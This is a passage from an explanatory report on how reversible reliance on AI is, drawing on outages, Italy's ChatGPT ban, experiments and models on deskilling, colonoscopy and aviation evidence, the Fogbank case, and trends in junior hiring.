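Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared users in Italy with users in France and Austria, more than 8,000 people in all. On an ordinary day, about 2.4% of those who listed an employer or other organisation published a finished version of software. In the first two working days of the ban, the Italian figure fell by about 1.2 percentage points, or roughly half, relative to France and Austria. After that, the difference was no longer detectable.

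That figure is uncertain, as the published margin of error allows for a fall of anywhere from about 9% to 91%. The economists also found no significant change in three broader measures of activity, and no effect on programmers who listed no organisation.

In their second paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), Kreitmeir and Raschky got a different result from data on more than 36,000 users. Less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better work during the ban, while experienced ones did less on routine tasks. Perhaps beginners had been losing time on poor suggestions from the early ChatGPT. Neither result is much of a guide to programming in 2026, when AI agents write whole programs.

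Italy was also a poor test of doing without AI because many people kept using it. Google searches for virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose after the ban, and so did use of the anonymity network Tor. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that programmers lost time looking for ways around the ban. If so, the quick recovery shows how fast people regained access to a chatbot and may not show how fast they learned to work without one.

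### Four days without a chatbot

A small Korean study, *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, came closer to real abstinence. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked frequent users to give up chatbots for four working days and write in a diary whenever they felt the urge to use one. Ten people, six of them students, completed the study and wrote 200 entries.

Most of them could still work, but they did less or did it less well. One wrote to a professor in imperfect English instead of polishing every sentence. Another gave up organising information, which they usually left to a chatbot, and a third worked overtime because finding teaching materials took so long. Several found thinking up search terms tiresome. They also hesitated to ask colleagues for help because they did not want to be a burden. Two who did ask found people more helpful than a chatbot.

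The participants reported some benefits too. They understood their work better when they had to reason through it themselves, and felt that the results were their own. With time for fewer tasks, they had to decide which ones mattered.

The study probably understates how dependent some people are. One student had never done a coding assignment without ChatGPT and would not have taken part if one had been due that week. One participant admitted at the end, "I've been putting things off," and someone who postpones an assignment for four days learns nothing about how to do it alone. All ten participants felt that chatbots had held back their skills, though a diary study cannot show whether they were right.

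### The outages of 3 September 2026

Several AI services sometimes fail at once without warning. On 3 September 2026, Claude began returning errors at about 13:23 UTC and Grok failed a few minutes later, according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*. A fault at OpenAI then kept some users out of ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex from 14:43 until a fix at 15:17. Anthropic's problem ended at 16:16, and parts of Grok were down for about three and a half hours, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). All three companies' services were therefore disrupted at the same time for at least 34 minutes. Some users also had trouble with Google's Gemini, but Google did not confirm an outage.

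During an AI outage, Americans filed more than 35,000 complaints about ChatGPT alone (Tiwari (2026), in *Global AI Blackout*). The Slovene computer magazine Monitor observed that, surprisingly, the world had not stopped, though programmers had to write their own code again (*Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026)).

Outages of a single service are common, but Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called it unusual for all three to fail together. Suppose each is down 0.5% of the time, and their failures are unrelated. All three would then be down together for

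0.005³ × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 4 seconds a year.

If three AI suppliers all relied on one piece of equipment that failed 0.1% of the time, they would be down together for nearly nine hours a year. A customer who pays for all three needs to know whether they share data centres, networks or power.

Grok and services from OpenAI and Anthropic failed on the same day, but it is unclear whether the failures had a common cause. The company behind Grok blamed a failure at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to other companies that use the site, without naming them. OpenAI blamed a routing error, and Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem. None of the three confirmed a common cause, and the large cloud providers reported no major failure. Failures can also spread between services that share no equipment, if users of one rush to another and overload it.

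### Why short interruptions understate the cost of long ones

An office can get through a short AI outage by postponing work. Suppose 100 insurance claims arrive at an office each day, and its staff can process up to 120 a day with AI but only 70 without it. A one-day outage leaves 30 claims waiting, which the staff clear in a day and a half once AI returns, and few customers notice. An outage of 60 working days leaves 1,800 claims, which take another 90 working days to clear. If AI never returns, the backlog grows by 30 claims a day until the office hires and trains about 43% more staff.

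Short interruptions also end before less frequent tasks come up. A company that loses its AI system for a week in May learns nothing about how it would prepare its annual accounts in January. During that week, it can keep using the software, reports and translations AI has already produced, because these go out of date slowly.

Ireland's health service had a much longer interruption, though it lost ordinary computer systems, not AI. Criminals encrypted the systems in May 2021, and restoring nearly all of them took about four months. Staff went back to paper records, and enough of them could still work that way for hospitals to keep treating patients. But hospitals cancelled many appointments, and those patients still needed care afterwards, so the disruption outlasted the repairs.

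In one respect, a short outage makes doing without AI look harder than it is, because people have no time to adapt. Over a year, they can relearn tasks, drop those that were never worth doing, hire staff and reorganise their offices. The daily disruption from a long withdrawal may therefore grow while the backlog builds and shrink as new staff arrive, but an outage of a few hours is too short to show either change.

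Test results also go out of date. An office might manage a week without AI in 2026 because half its staff remember the old procedure. If most of them have left by 2031, or have lost the skill through disuse, the office could fail the same test. Companies that have rehired people after replacing them with AI could often still find workers who knew the job. An office can check whether it can still work without AI by switching it off for a longer period each year, with real deadlines, and recording which tasks it could not finish.

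### Suppliers, standards and fallbacks on the reversibility scale

Changing AI suppliers is fast where rivals offer similar models, as the Pentagon's experience suggests. It is slow when many other programs depend on how one model behaves, and the Australian bank's five years are a rough guide to how slow. Leaving a shared standard can be fast if its users already have an organisation that can set a date, as the southern railways did. Otherwise it is usually slow, as in Sweden, where twelve years passed between the referendum and the change.

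An organisation can quickly return to working without AI if it still has its old procedures and people who know them. If it has to recruit and train people to do the work, the return will be slow, taking at least as long as the training. If nobody is left to teach the work, it could take a generation, but Italy's four-week ban and Korea's four-day study were far too short to test that.

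## Loss of skill in people who work with AI

An organisation can become less able to work without AI even if nobody leaves. A translator who lets AI draft everything for three years may, if the AI is withdrawn, translate more slowly and less accurately than before. Deskilling is the loss of a person's ability to do a task unaided after relying on a tool for it. It is easy to reverse if the skill comes back with a few weeks of practice, but people may have no reason to practise while AI is available.

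### A model of skill loss and return

*Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this problem. If the people in the model were translators, one who worked without AI would earn an amount equal to their skill, *s*, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (expert). Those who used AI would all earn *b*, regardless of skill.

Skill grows with practice and erodes with reliance on AI:

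ds/dt = λ_H(1 − s) without AI, and ds/dt = −λ_A·s with AI,

where λ_H is the speed of relearning and λ_A the speed of erosion. In the main example both are 0.2, and the unit of time is the average gap between the occasions when a translator reconsiders whether to use AI. If that gap is a week, an expert who takes up AI loses half their skill in about three and a half weeks. Someone with no skill who gives up AI gets halfway to expertise in the same time.

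Translators who are reconsidering look at a randomly chosen colleague. If that colleague works the other way, they copy the colleague with probability

1/2 + 0.4 × (the colleague's earnings − their own).

They copy the method but not the skill, so a long-time AI user who imitates a successful expert earns very little at first.

Suppose that every translator is an expert who earns 1, and that one of them tries AI and earns *b* instead. AI use dies out if *b* is below 1 and spreads if *b* is above 1, because colleagues then copy the AI user more often than the AI user copies them. The speed at which skill erodes does not matter here, because the experts have not yet lost any.

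If everyone uses AI and has no skill left, a translator who gives it up is what Lambiotte calls a holdout. The holdout earns nothing at first, so colleagues are unlikely to follow and the holdout is likely to go back to AI. A holdout who persists becomes more skilled and more worth copying. Working without AI spreads only if each holdout wins over more than one colleague, on average, before giving up. The chances of winning someone over and of giving up depend on the same gap in earnings, and one rises as the other falls. They balance when the holdout's average skill while holding out equals *b*. If that average is higher than *b*, the group returns to working without AI.

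A simplified version gives a rough figure. If earnings had no influence, a holdout would go back to AI at a rate of 0.5 a week, and their average skill until then would be

λ_H/(λ_H + 0.5) = 0.2/0.7 ≈ 0.29.

In the full model, the least skilled holdouts give up first, which raises the average skill of the rest. The threshold in this model is 0.32. If people relearn twice as fast, the threshold is 0.4/0.9 ≈ 0.44 by the rough calculation and 0.49 in the full model.

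When AI's payoff is between 0.32 and 1, a group of translators stays as it is, whether expert or dependent on AI, an effect called hysteresis. If the payoff rises from 0.2 to 1.1 and later falls to 0.6, the translators adopt AI during the rise and keep using it after the fall, although each of them could once earn 1 without it.

### Relearning and erosion have different effects

Lambiotte's main result is that the speed of relearning determines whether a dependent group can recover, while the speed of erosion determines how easily a mixed group becomes dependent. The speed of erosion doesn't affect recovery because a holdout in a fully dependent group starts with no skill, however long the skill took to erode. Faster relearning lets such a group recover at a higher payoff from AI. By Lambiotte's formula, relearning would have to be a little over three times as fast as in the main example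 for a fully dependent group to recover when that payoff is 0.6.

In a group where some people still work without AI, faster skill erosion leaves those who have recently returned to unaided work less skilled. When the payoff from using AI is 0.6 and skills have had time to adjust, the group tips into dependence once about 59% of its members use AI. That threshold falls to 48% if skills erode twice as fast and rises to 71% if they erode half as fast.

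Who has the skill also matters. Lambiotte simulated groups that started with 70% of people using AI and the same average skill. Some ended with everyone using AI, and others with no one using it. The skill of people who worked without AI affected the outcome about three times as much as the skill of AI users, because colleagues could see its benefits. An office that wants to stay able to work without AI might therefore do better to have a few people who are very good at it than to give everyone an occasional refresher.

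In this model, a temporary advantage for AI can have a permanent effect. Lambiotte made 2% of decisions random, so that a few people always tried the other method, and temporarily raised AI's payoff from 0.6 to 1.2, as a period of low prices might. When the advantage lasted 15 weeks, every simulated group went back to working mostly without AI. At 16 weeks, 30% of the groups stayed with AI, and at 17 weeks all of them did. When skills eroded a quarter as fast, the advantage had to last about 37 weeks.

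### How far to trust the model

Lambiotte did not calibrate the model to data, so the weeks and percentages are illustrations, not forecasts. The model also applies only where experts can still outperform AI. If *b* is above 1, universal adoption is the only stable outcome, and people do not go back to working without AI, however fast they can relearn. An employer might still want staff who can keep working during an outage, but would have to pay them to practise, since they would never take it up by imitating others.

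The translators in the model are also very short-sighted. When AI pays 0.6, a dependent translator who gave it up and kept practising would earn less for the first few weeks and more afterwards, and would have earned more in total after about eleven weeks. Anyone who planned three months ahead would give up AI without waiting for colleagues to do the same. Real people take courses and serve apprenticeships at low pay, so the model probably overstates lock-in for skills that come back within weeks. Lock-in is more plausible for skills that take years to recover, or where an employer won't accept slow work in the meantime.

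The model also assumes that AI benefits everyone equally. In one version, Lambiotte let skilled people benefit more from AI than unskilled people. The range of payoffs in which both outcomes were stable shrank from 0.24 to 0.05 as this advantage grew, because losing skill then made AI less attractive too.

Two other models give similar results under slightly different assumptions. One of them, *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026), gives more weight to crowding, meaning that AI-assisted work loses value as more people produce similar work. In its main example, AI use jumps when its benefit rises past 0.925 and drops only when the benefit falls below 0.325. More varied AI output would reduce crowding and make widespread use harder to reverse.

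Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, assume that people need some skill in order to learn more. In their equations, someone with no skill learns about 25 times more slowly than someone with half of it, so a nearly complete loss is nearly permanent. Lambiotte assumes the opposite, that progress is fastest from zero. Which assumption is right matters a great deal for reversibility, but the data that Park and colleagues use cannot settle it. For each of four fields, they fitted the speed of forgetting to a single measurement of decline, and in aviation they treated a 38% failure rate on a test of pilots as a 38% loss of skill. Better evidence has to come from observing what people can do after AI is taken away from them.

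### Experiments that take AI away

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 people for three online experiments. In each, they gave some randomly chosen participants an AI assistant that could supply the correct answer on request. After about ten minutes, they removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three final problems. Participants could skip problems without penalty, and correct answers earned no extra money.

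| Task | People analysed | Solved: had AI earlier | Solved: never had AI | Skipped: had AI earlier | Skipped: never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but weak participants who had AI could meet that requirement by asking it for the answers. In the second experiment, they used an unaided test at the start instead. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

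People who already know fractions are unlikely to forget them in ten minutes. More likely, those with AI got less practice on the harder problems and had become less willing to make an effort. In the second experiment, participants who said they had mostly asked AI for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. Participants chose how to use the assistant, though, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Liu and colleagues tested everyone immediately, so they do not know whether the effect lasts for hours or days.

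*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer experiment in which 124 graduates had a new task to learn, putting six objects in order by following a set of clues. They worked unaided, then spent 20 minutes on the task in one of three groups, then worked unaided again. One group had no AI. The other two could ask a simulated AI to reveal an object's position, but lost 0.1 or 0.18 points for each request.

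Nearly everyone improved. People started at about two correctly placed objects a minute. Those without AI gained 1.95, those with expensive AI gained 1.66, and those with cheap AI gained 1.32. The last difference is weak evidence because it passed only a lenient statistical test. At the end, the groups were equally accurate, but the cheap-AI group took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the group without AI. How often people asked for help did not predict how much they improved, but the share of time they spent thinking before asking did, though only just.

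Neither experiment shows people losing an established skill. The puzzle solvers who used AI learned less than they might have, and the people doing fractions may just have stopped trying as hard. To test for a loss of skill, researchers have to study people who were already skilled.

### Colonoscopies in Poland, Norway and Japan

During a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera passes. Hospitals record how often each doctor finds an adenoma, so this is one of the few jobs where researchers can measure people's unaided skill before and after they start using AI.

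*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021 and turned it on or off depending on the date. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of patients. In the three months after, they found an adenoma in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), a summary for the American College of Gastroenterology.

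Zhou notes that the patients before and after differed somewhat, and that the study did not record how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. The doctors were also much busier. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed them to see patients on the waiting list, and the number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. This suggests that a change in patients or workload explains part of the fall, although doctors who had become less attentive might also do worse with AI.

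*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. The seven less experienced doctors did so in 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%, but the last figure was no better than the first once the researchers allowed for differences between patients. The study found no significant loss or gain of unaided skill in either group. The result for the less experienced group is less certain because three of its doctors did 25 procedures or fewer in the final phase.

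A Japanese hospital put AI in half of its examination rooms for three years. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) compared 2,356 patients examined with AI to the same number examined without it. Unaided detection kept improving among doctors who had been good at finding adenomas beforehand and stayed much the same among the others.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains why their result differs from the Polish one. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Perhaps doctors look less carefully when they expect help, and recover once they know that none is coming. The effect would then be a lapse of attention that is quick to reverse. But the Japanese doctors also alternated between rooms with and without AI, and their unaided work did not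 get worse. Three years of added experience may have hidden a loss in the Japanese doctors, whereas the Polish study's three months were too short for that.

Another difference is that the Polish figure includes adenomas of any size, while the Norwegian one leaves out the smallest polyps. In Poland, the average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was the same before and after AI. Doctors there may have missed more small growths without missing more large ones, a change the Norwegian study would not have detected.

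The results are also closer than they look, because all of them are uncertain. The Polish data are consistent with a fall of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the published margin of error allows for a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. A real loss of three or four points would fit both studies.

A letter about the Japanese study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), suggests a different problem, that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. Doctors working without AI found more large adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers as doctors working with it. If distraction is the cause, switching AI off would end the harm.

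Sánchez (*Augmentation or erosion?*, 2026) searched four medical databases in the summer of 2026 and found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that the effect still needed confirming and had no established remedy. On present evidence, using AI for a few months may make experienced doctors somewhat less thorough when they work without it, but probably does not remove their skill. No one has yet tested doctors who have used AI for nearly every procedure for ten years.

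### How quickly lost skill returns

People who seem to have forgotten something usually relearn it faster than they first learned it. Hermann Ebbinghaus showed this in 1885 by memorising lists of nonsense syllables, waiting, and then timing how long it took to memorise them again. His measure, called savings, is

1 − (time to relearn)/(time to learn at first).

Relearning took him about a third less time than the original learning after one day, and still about a fifth less after a month. A test on the day AI is withdrawn therefore makes the loss look more permanent than it is, because it doesn't measure how fast people will improve. This also counts against Park and colleagues' assumption, at least for people who once had the skill, because such people can score close to zero and still learn faster than a beginner.

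How much people lose without practice depends on the task and on how well they learned it. In 1998, Winfred Arthur and colleagues combined 53 studies and found that after more than a year without practice, the average person's performance had fallen by 1.4 standard deviations, roughly from the middle of the original group to its bottom 8%. People lost more skill at mental tasks than at physical ones. Many of these studies trained beginners on an unfamiliar task, and experts probably keep more. Harry Bahrick (1984) tested 733 people who had studied Spanish at school or university. Their knowledge declined for three to six years and then hardly changed for about 25 years. Those who had learned the most Spanish kept the most.

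Frigerio and colleagues cite research that puts the half-life of unused mental skills at weeks to months. Bahrick's results suggest that well-learned skills have no single half-life, as with the Brazilian electricity savings.

### Pilots and manual flying

Airline pilots have worked with automation for longer than almost anyone else. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 of them fly a Boeing 747 simulator with progressively less automation. Their ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with mental work, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. Language models mostly take over mental work, so the pilots' trouble with these mental tasks is a better guide to what office workers might lose than their manual flying is.

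A loss like this can be fatal when automation stops suddenly. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The crew lost control of the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. Investigators found that the co-pilots had had no training in flying by hand at high altitude, so at least part of the problem was missing training rather than lost skill.

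Airlines can restore a pilot's skills quickly because they have simulators, instructors and an agreed standard to test against. An American airline pilot who has not made three take-offs and landings in the past 90 days must requalify, and can do so in a simulator. In 2013, the US aviation regulator urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Few other employers have anything comparable. A law firm could give its staff old contracts with known errors and have them check these without AI, but no regulator requires it to, and the staff time would cost money.

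In Park and colleagues' simulations, reserving a fifth of tasks for unaided work preserved most of people's skill. Evidence from aviation suggests that regular practice works, but it doesn't establish that a fifth is the right amount. The practice also needs to include the mental tasks that automation normally does.

### The US Navy's return to the stars

The US Navy reversed an organisation-wide loss of skill in celestial navigation, which is finding a ship's position from the sun and stars. The Naval Academy dropped its main course in the subject in the late 1990s, and the Navy had ended most of its training by 2006, because GPS was far easier and more accurate. Officers later worried that an enemy could jam or hack GPS. The Navy resumed training for ships' navigators in 2011, and the Academy began teaching its students again in 2015.

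Once the Navy decided to teach celestial navigation again, restarting was fairly easy. Merchant navies had never stopped teaching it, since international rules still required their officers to learn it. Instructors, textbooks and almanacs were still available. If every fleet had given it up for fifty years, the Navy would have had to rebuild the teaching from books, without anyone who could show a student how to steady a sextant on a rolling deck. People pass on this kind of tacit knowledge through practice and do not fully write it down.

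The reversal was also incomplete, because it restored a basic fallback but not the earlier level of skill. The Academy's first new lessons took about three hours, enough to explain the method but not to make officers as skilled as the navigators who had once taken sightings every day. The Navy also kept using GPS, so its officers still had little reason to practise.

### Skill lost and skill never learned

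Someone who has lost a skill and someone who never learned it can get the same score on a test without AI, but the first will improve much sooner. Suppose learning to check contracts takes 400 hours, and a lapsed expert needs 100 hours to relearn it. If a firm with 20 lapsed experts stops using AI, they need 2,000 hours of practice in total. If ten of them have retired and the firm has replaced them with people who have always used AI, the total is 5,000 hours. Once the firm has replaced all 20 this way, the total is 8,000 hours, and nobody there can teach the work.

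The reversal cost in this example quadruples, even though no individual's skill has declined since the first date. A firm that tests only its experienced staff would not notice the change. The problem would arise even if the firm kept hiring as many beginners as before, and many employers may hire fewer.

Beginners can still learn while using AI, depending on how it helps them. In an experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school students, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found that those who practised mathematics with unrestricted access to GPT-4 scored 17% lower on a later exam without it than students who had practised alone. A version designed to give hints instead of answers largely removed the difference. In colonoscopy, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with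 AI later did better than those who had trained without it. The study compared only six doctors, but the result is plausible because a box drawn around a polyp shows trainees what to look for, and they still have to move the camera and decide what to do. A student given a finished answer to a mathematics problem doesn't have to work it out.

### Skills on the reversibility scale

People who put in less effort after a few minutes or months with AI can probably reverse that quickly. They can probably also regain an established skill quickly if they have instructors, time to practise and a reason to do it, as airline pilots do. Without those conditions, recovery may be slow, because people who keep using AI at work will not relearn the skill unless they practise it deliberately.

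Skills that people never learned are slow to build. A doctor needs several years to learn them, and rebuilding them takes on the order of a generation if the next practitioners have to work out the tacit part again from written records.

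## Loss of occupations and of the routes into them

A society can lose a skill if employers stop taking beginners. The experts work as well as ever until they retire, but nobody replaces them. Courses close for lack of students, and firms that used to train people no longer have anyone who knows how. Each employer has a reason not to train beginners, because training is expensive and a rival can hire them away once trained. If AI does the simple work that used to help pay for their training, fewer firms will offer it.

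### Fewer entrants now, fewer experts in ten years

Suppose 1,000 people enter a profession each year. They need ten years to become expert and then work for another 30, so the profession has 10,000 trainees and 30,000 experts. Employers then halve the intake for five years before restoring it.

Taking on 2,500 fewer people eventually reduces the number of experts by about 8%. The number does not change for the first ten years, because everyone who qualifies in that time entered before the cut. It then falls by 500 a year, from 30,000 to 27,500 in year 15, and stays there until year 40, when the people who were not taken on would have begun to retire.

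Doubling the intake for two and a half years would replace the trainees lost to the cut. If employers do this straight after the cut, the shortage of experts lasts from year 10 to the middle of year 18. If they wait until year 15, when the shortage is at its worst, it lasts ten years longer. Persuading experts to retire two and a half years later would also fill the gap, without the ten-year wait for new trainees to become experts.

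Extra trainees need teachers. If two experts can together train one beginner while doing their own work, the remaining 27,500 experts could teach 13,750 trainees at a time. That is enough to double the intake for two and a half years, which never puts more than 12,500 people in training at once. A complete halt that lasts longer is much harder to repair.

| Years without entrants | Experts when hiring resumes | Experts ten years after that | Trainees they could then teach |
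|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30,000 | 25,000 | 12,500 |
| 10 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| 20 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| 30 | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |

Restoring the old intake requires enough teachers for 10,000 trainees. After a ten-year halt, the profession has just enough, but none to spare for catching up. After a twenty-year halt, it can restart at only about half its old rate, and it keeps shrinking for another twenty years because experts retire faster than trainees qualify. After a thirty-year halt, it still has 10,000 experts, but the last of them retires just as the first new trainees finish.

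An employer who cuts intake because of AI is relying on a forecast of what AI will do a decade later. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. American hospitals kept training them and were still short of radiologists in 2025. If they had taken his advice, the shortage would have been worse, and they could not have corrected it quickly.

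When employers cut junior hiring, students can respond by avoiding the profession, which shrinks the supply of new workers more than employers intended. In the 1970s, the economist Richard Freeman found that the number of Americans who chose to study engineering depended on starting salaries at the time. Those students graduated several years later, when the market had often changed, so shortages and gluts alternated. Students who avoid a profession in 2026 because its junior jobs are scarce will not be available if employers want to hire them in 2031.

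### Know-how that people lost and had to recover

Once experts retire, their successors have only the buildings, the finished products and the written records. In 1995, sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi examined how much written records would help someone build a nuclear weapon. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their distinction between tacit knowledge and explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and copy.

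MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote in The Independent that the physicist Eugene Wigner had advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bomb, because the task would be too easy. The work eventually required several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

Los Alamos took a little over two years to develop the first atomic bomb. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but took four years after the war to test a copy. Britain took more than five years to test a bomb after deciding to build one, although some of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. Both countries spent much of that time producing plutonium, so these figures do not measure tacit knowledge by itself, but they do show that most of the work remained after a country had the design.

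MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that nuclear weapons could to some extent be "uninvented" if designers stopped work for long enough. A later government would have to reinvent them, though it would know they were possible and have better computers and machine tools than the first designers had.

The American government has since had to reinvent Fogbank, a classified material used in some nuclear warheads. The original plant closed at least partly because the material is extremely hazardous, according to Godsberg's *Thought for the day, courtesy of Fogbank*. In 2000, officials decided to make Fogbank again to refurbish old warheads (The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* gives the date). A government audit quoted in Fox News' *Nuclear warhead upgrade delayed government labs forgot how to make parts* found that the agency in charge "had kept few records of the process"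 and that almost all the staff who understood it had by then retired or left.

Engineers had a tentative process for making Fogbank by March 2007, but the material had problems in the final tests. The agency made it an emergency priority that September, and that effort failed too. Engineers found a workable method about a year later, after going $69 million over budget, not counting the cost of building a new plant. The Navy received the first refurbished warhead seven months after that. By then the whole programme had taken nearly a decade, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War*.

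Los Alamos later explained that one of the original ingredients had contained an impurity the finished material needed, and that the modern process removed it. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* summarizes this explanation. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so they could not have recorded this or taught it to anyone.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued that poor planning and management contributed at least as much to the delay as the lack of a trained workforce. It also objected that people were using the story to argue for new weapons and factories. Better managers would probably have finished sooner, so eight years is a high estimate of the time needed to recover a process like this. But they would have had the same poor records and would still have had to discover the impurity.

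Organisations can also lose know-how while they are still producing. Aircraft makers usually need fewer labour hours for each successive plane as their workers gain experience. In *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard studied the Lockheed L-1011 TriStar, an airliner whose orders fluctuated much more than those for military aircraft. When production slumped in the later 1970s, the hours needed per plane rose again. Benkard estimated that Lockheed kept only about 61% of its production experience from one year to the next. Layoffs and staff turnover are a likely reason.

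Suppose an aircraft factory needs 20% fewer hours per plane each time its experience doubles, and keeps 61% of its experience after each year without production. If it restarts after two years, it has 0.61² ≈ 37% of its experience left and needs about 37% more hours per plane. It can regain the experience by building more planes, so the loss is expensive but not permanent. Estimates of how fast organisations lose knowledge vary widely. Linda Argote and colleagues calculated in 1990 that American wartime shipyards would keep only about 3% of their knowledge after a year without production, but Peter Thompson later studied the same shipbuilding programme and found that they lost it much more slowly.

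### Young people's jobs since ChatGPT

The best evidence on whether AI is closing the routes into professions comes from payroll records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI, while it grew by about 10% in the rest. If it had kept pace in the exposed occupations, it would have been 1.10 times its old level instead of 0.89, so the shortfall is

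1 − 0.89/1.10 ≈ 19%.

Experienced workers had no comparable shortfall, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. Employers were hiring fewer young people into jobs exposed to AI, but young people were not leaving those jobs faster than other jobs.

In the example above, taking 19% fewer entrants for five years would eventually remove 950 of the 30,000 experts, or about 3%. A shortfall of this size would not yet endanger a profession, but the loss would be larger if the reduction lasted for decades or were concentrated in a few occupations.

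Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) found a similar pattern in the résumés of 62 million Americans at 285,000 firms. They counted a firm as an adopter of generative AI if it advertised jobs for people to integrate the technology into its business. After adoption, junior employment at these firms fell sharply compared with junior employment at other firms, mainly because hiring slowed, while senior employment hardly changed. Adopters may differ from other firms in ways that would have reduced junior hiring anyway.

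In France, firms have given young people fewer permanent contracts since late 2022, especially in occupations exposed to AI. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the fall at 75,000 contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But *Generative AI*, the Banque de France study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues that produced the figure, found that fewer contracts were ending too. Firms that use AI intensively had about the same total employment as other firms. The fall in hiring therefore partly reflects fewer people changing jobs, and does not translate directly into fewer people in work.

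Economists disagree about how much of the decline AI has caused. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for how many graduates work in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations fell from 18 percentage points to 9 and became only weakly statistically significant. This may be because graduates have had a few bad years for other reasons, or because AI is best at the kind of work they do. Trends in the exposed occupations also differed from those in other occupations before ChatGPT was released, particularly during the pandemic.

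Remote work is another possible cause. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler studied 243 million hires in four English-speaking countries and found that the effect of AI largely disappeared once they controlled for remote work, according to HRD's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs*. Managers may not want to hire beginners they cannot supervise in person. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for remote work using Lambert and Schindler's measure, the gap they had found shrank only from 18 points to 15. The two causes are hard to separate because jobs that people can do from home also tend to be easier to automate, as Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) argues from the French data.

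Canadian evidence is also mixed. A Statistics Canada study from November 2026, reported in MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*, found that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. Earlier in the year, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026) found that employment had generally grown regardless of an occupation's exposure, though growth was weaker for people under 30 than for those aged 30 to 49, according to Academica's *StatCan analysis examines impact of generative AI on workforce*. The Bank of Canada, however, found that unemployed people were having more trouble getting work in highly exposed occupations. The gap in job-finding rates between the most and least exposed workers grew from 2.2 percentage points in 2015–2019 to 13.9 points in 2025, according to The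 Logic. Workers in both groups lost or left their jobs at about the same rate.

These results are compatible if a general slump in hiring explains most of the fall in Canada and AI adds to it in some occupations. The cause matters because withdrawing AI would not bring back junior jobs that disappeared for another reason.

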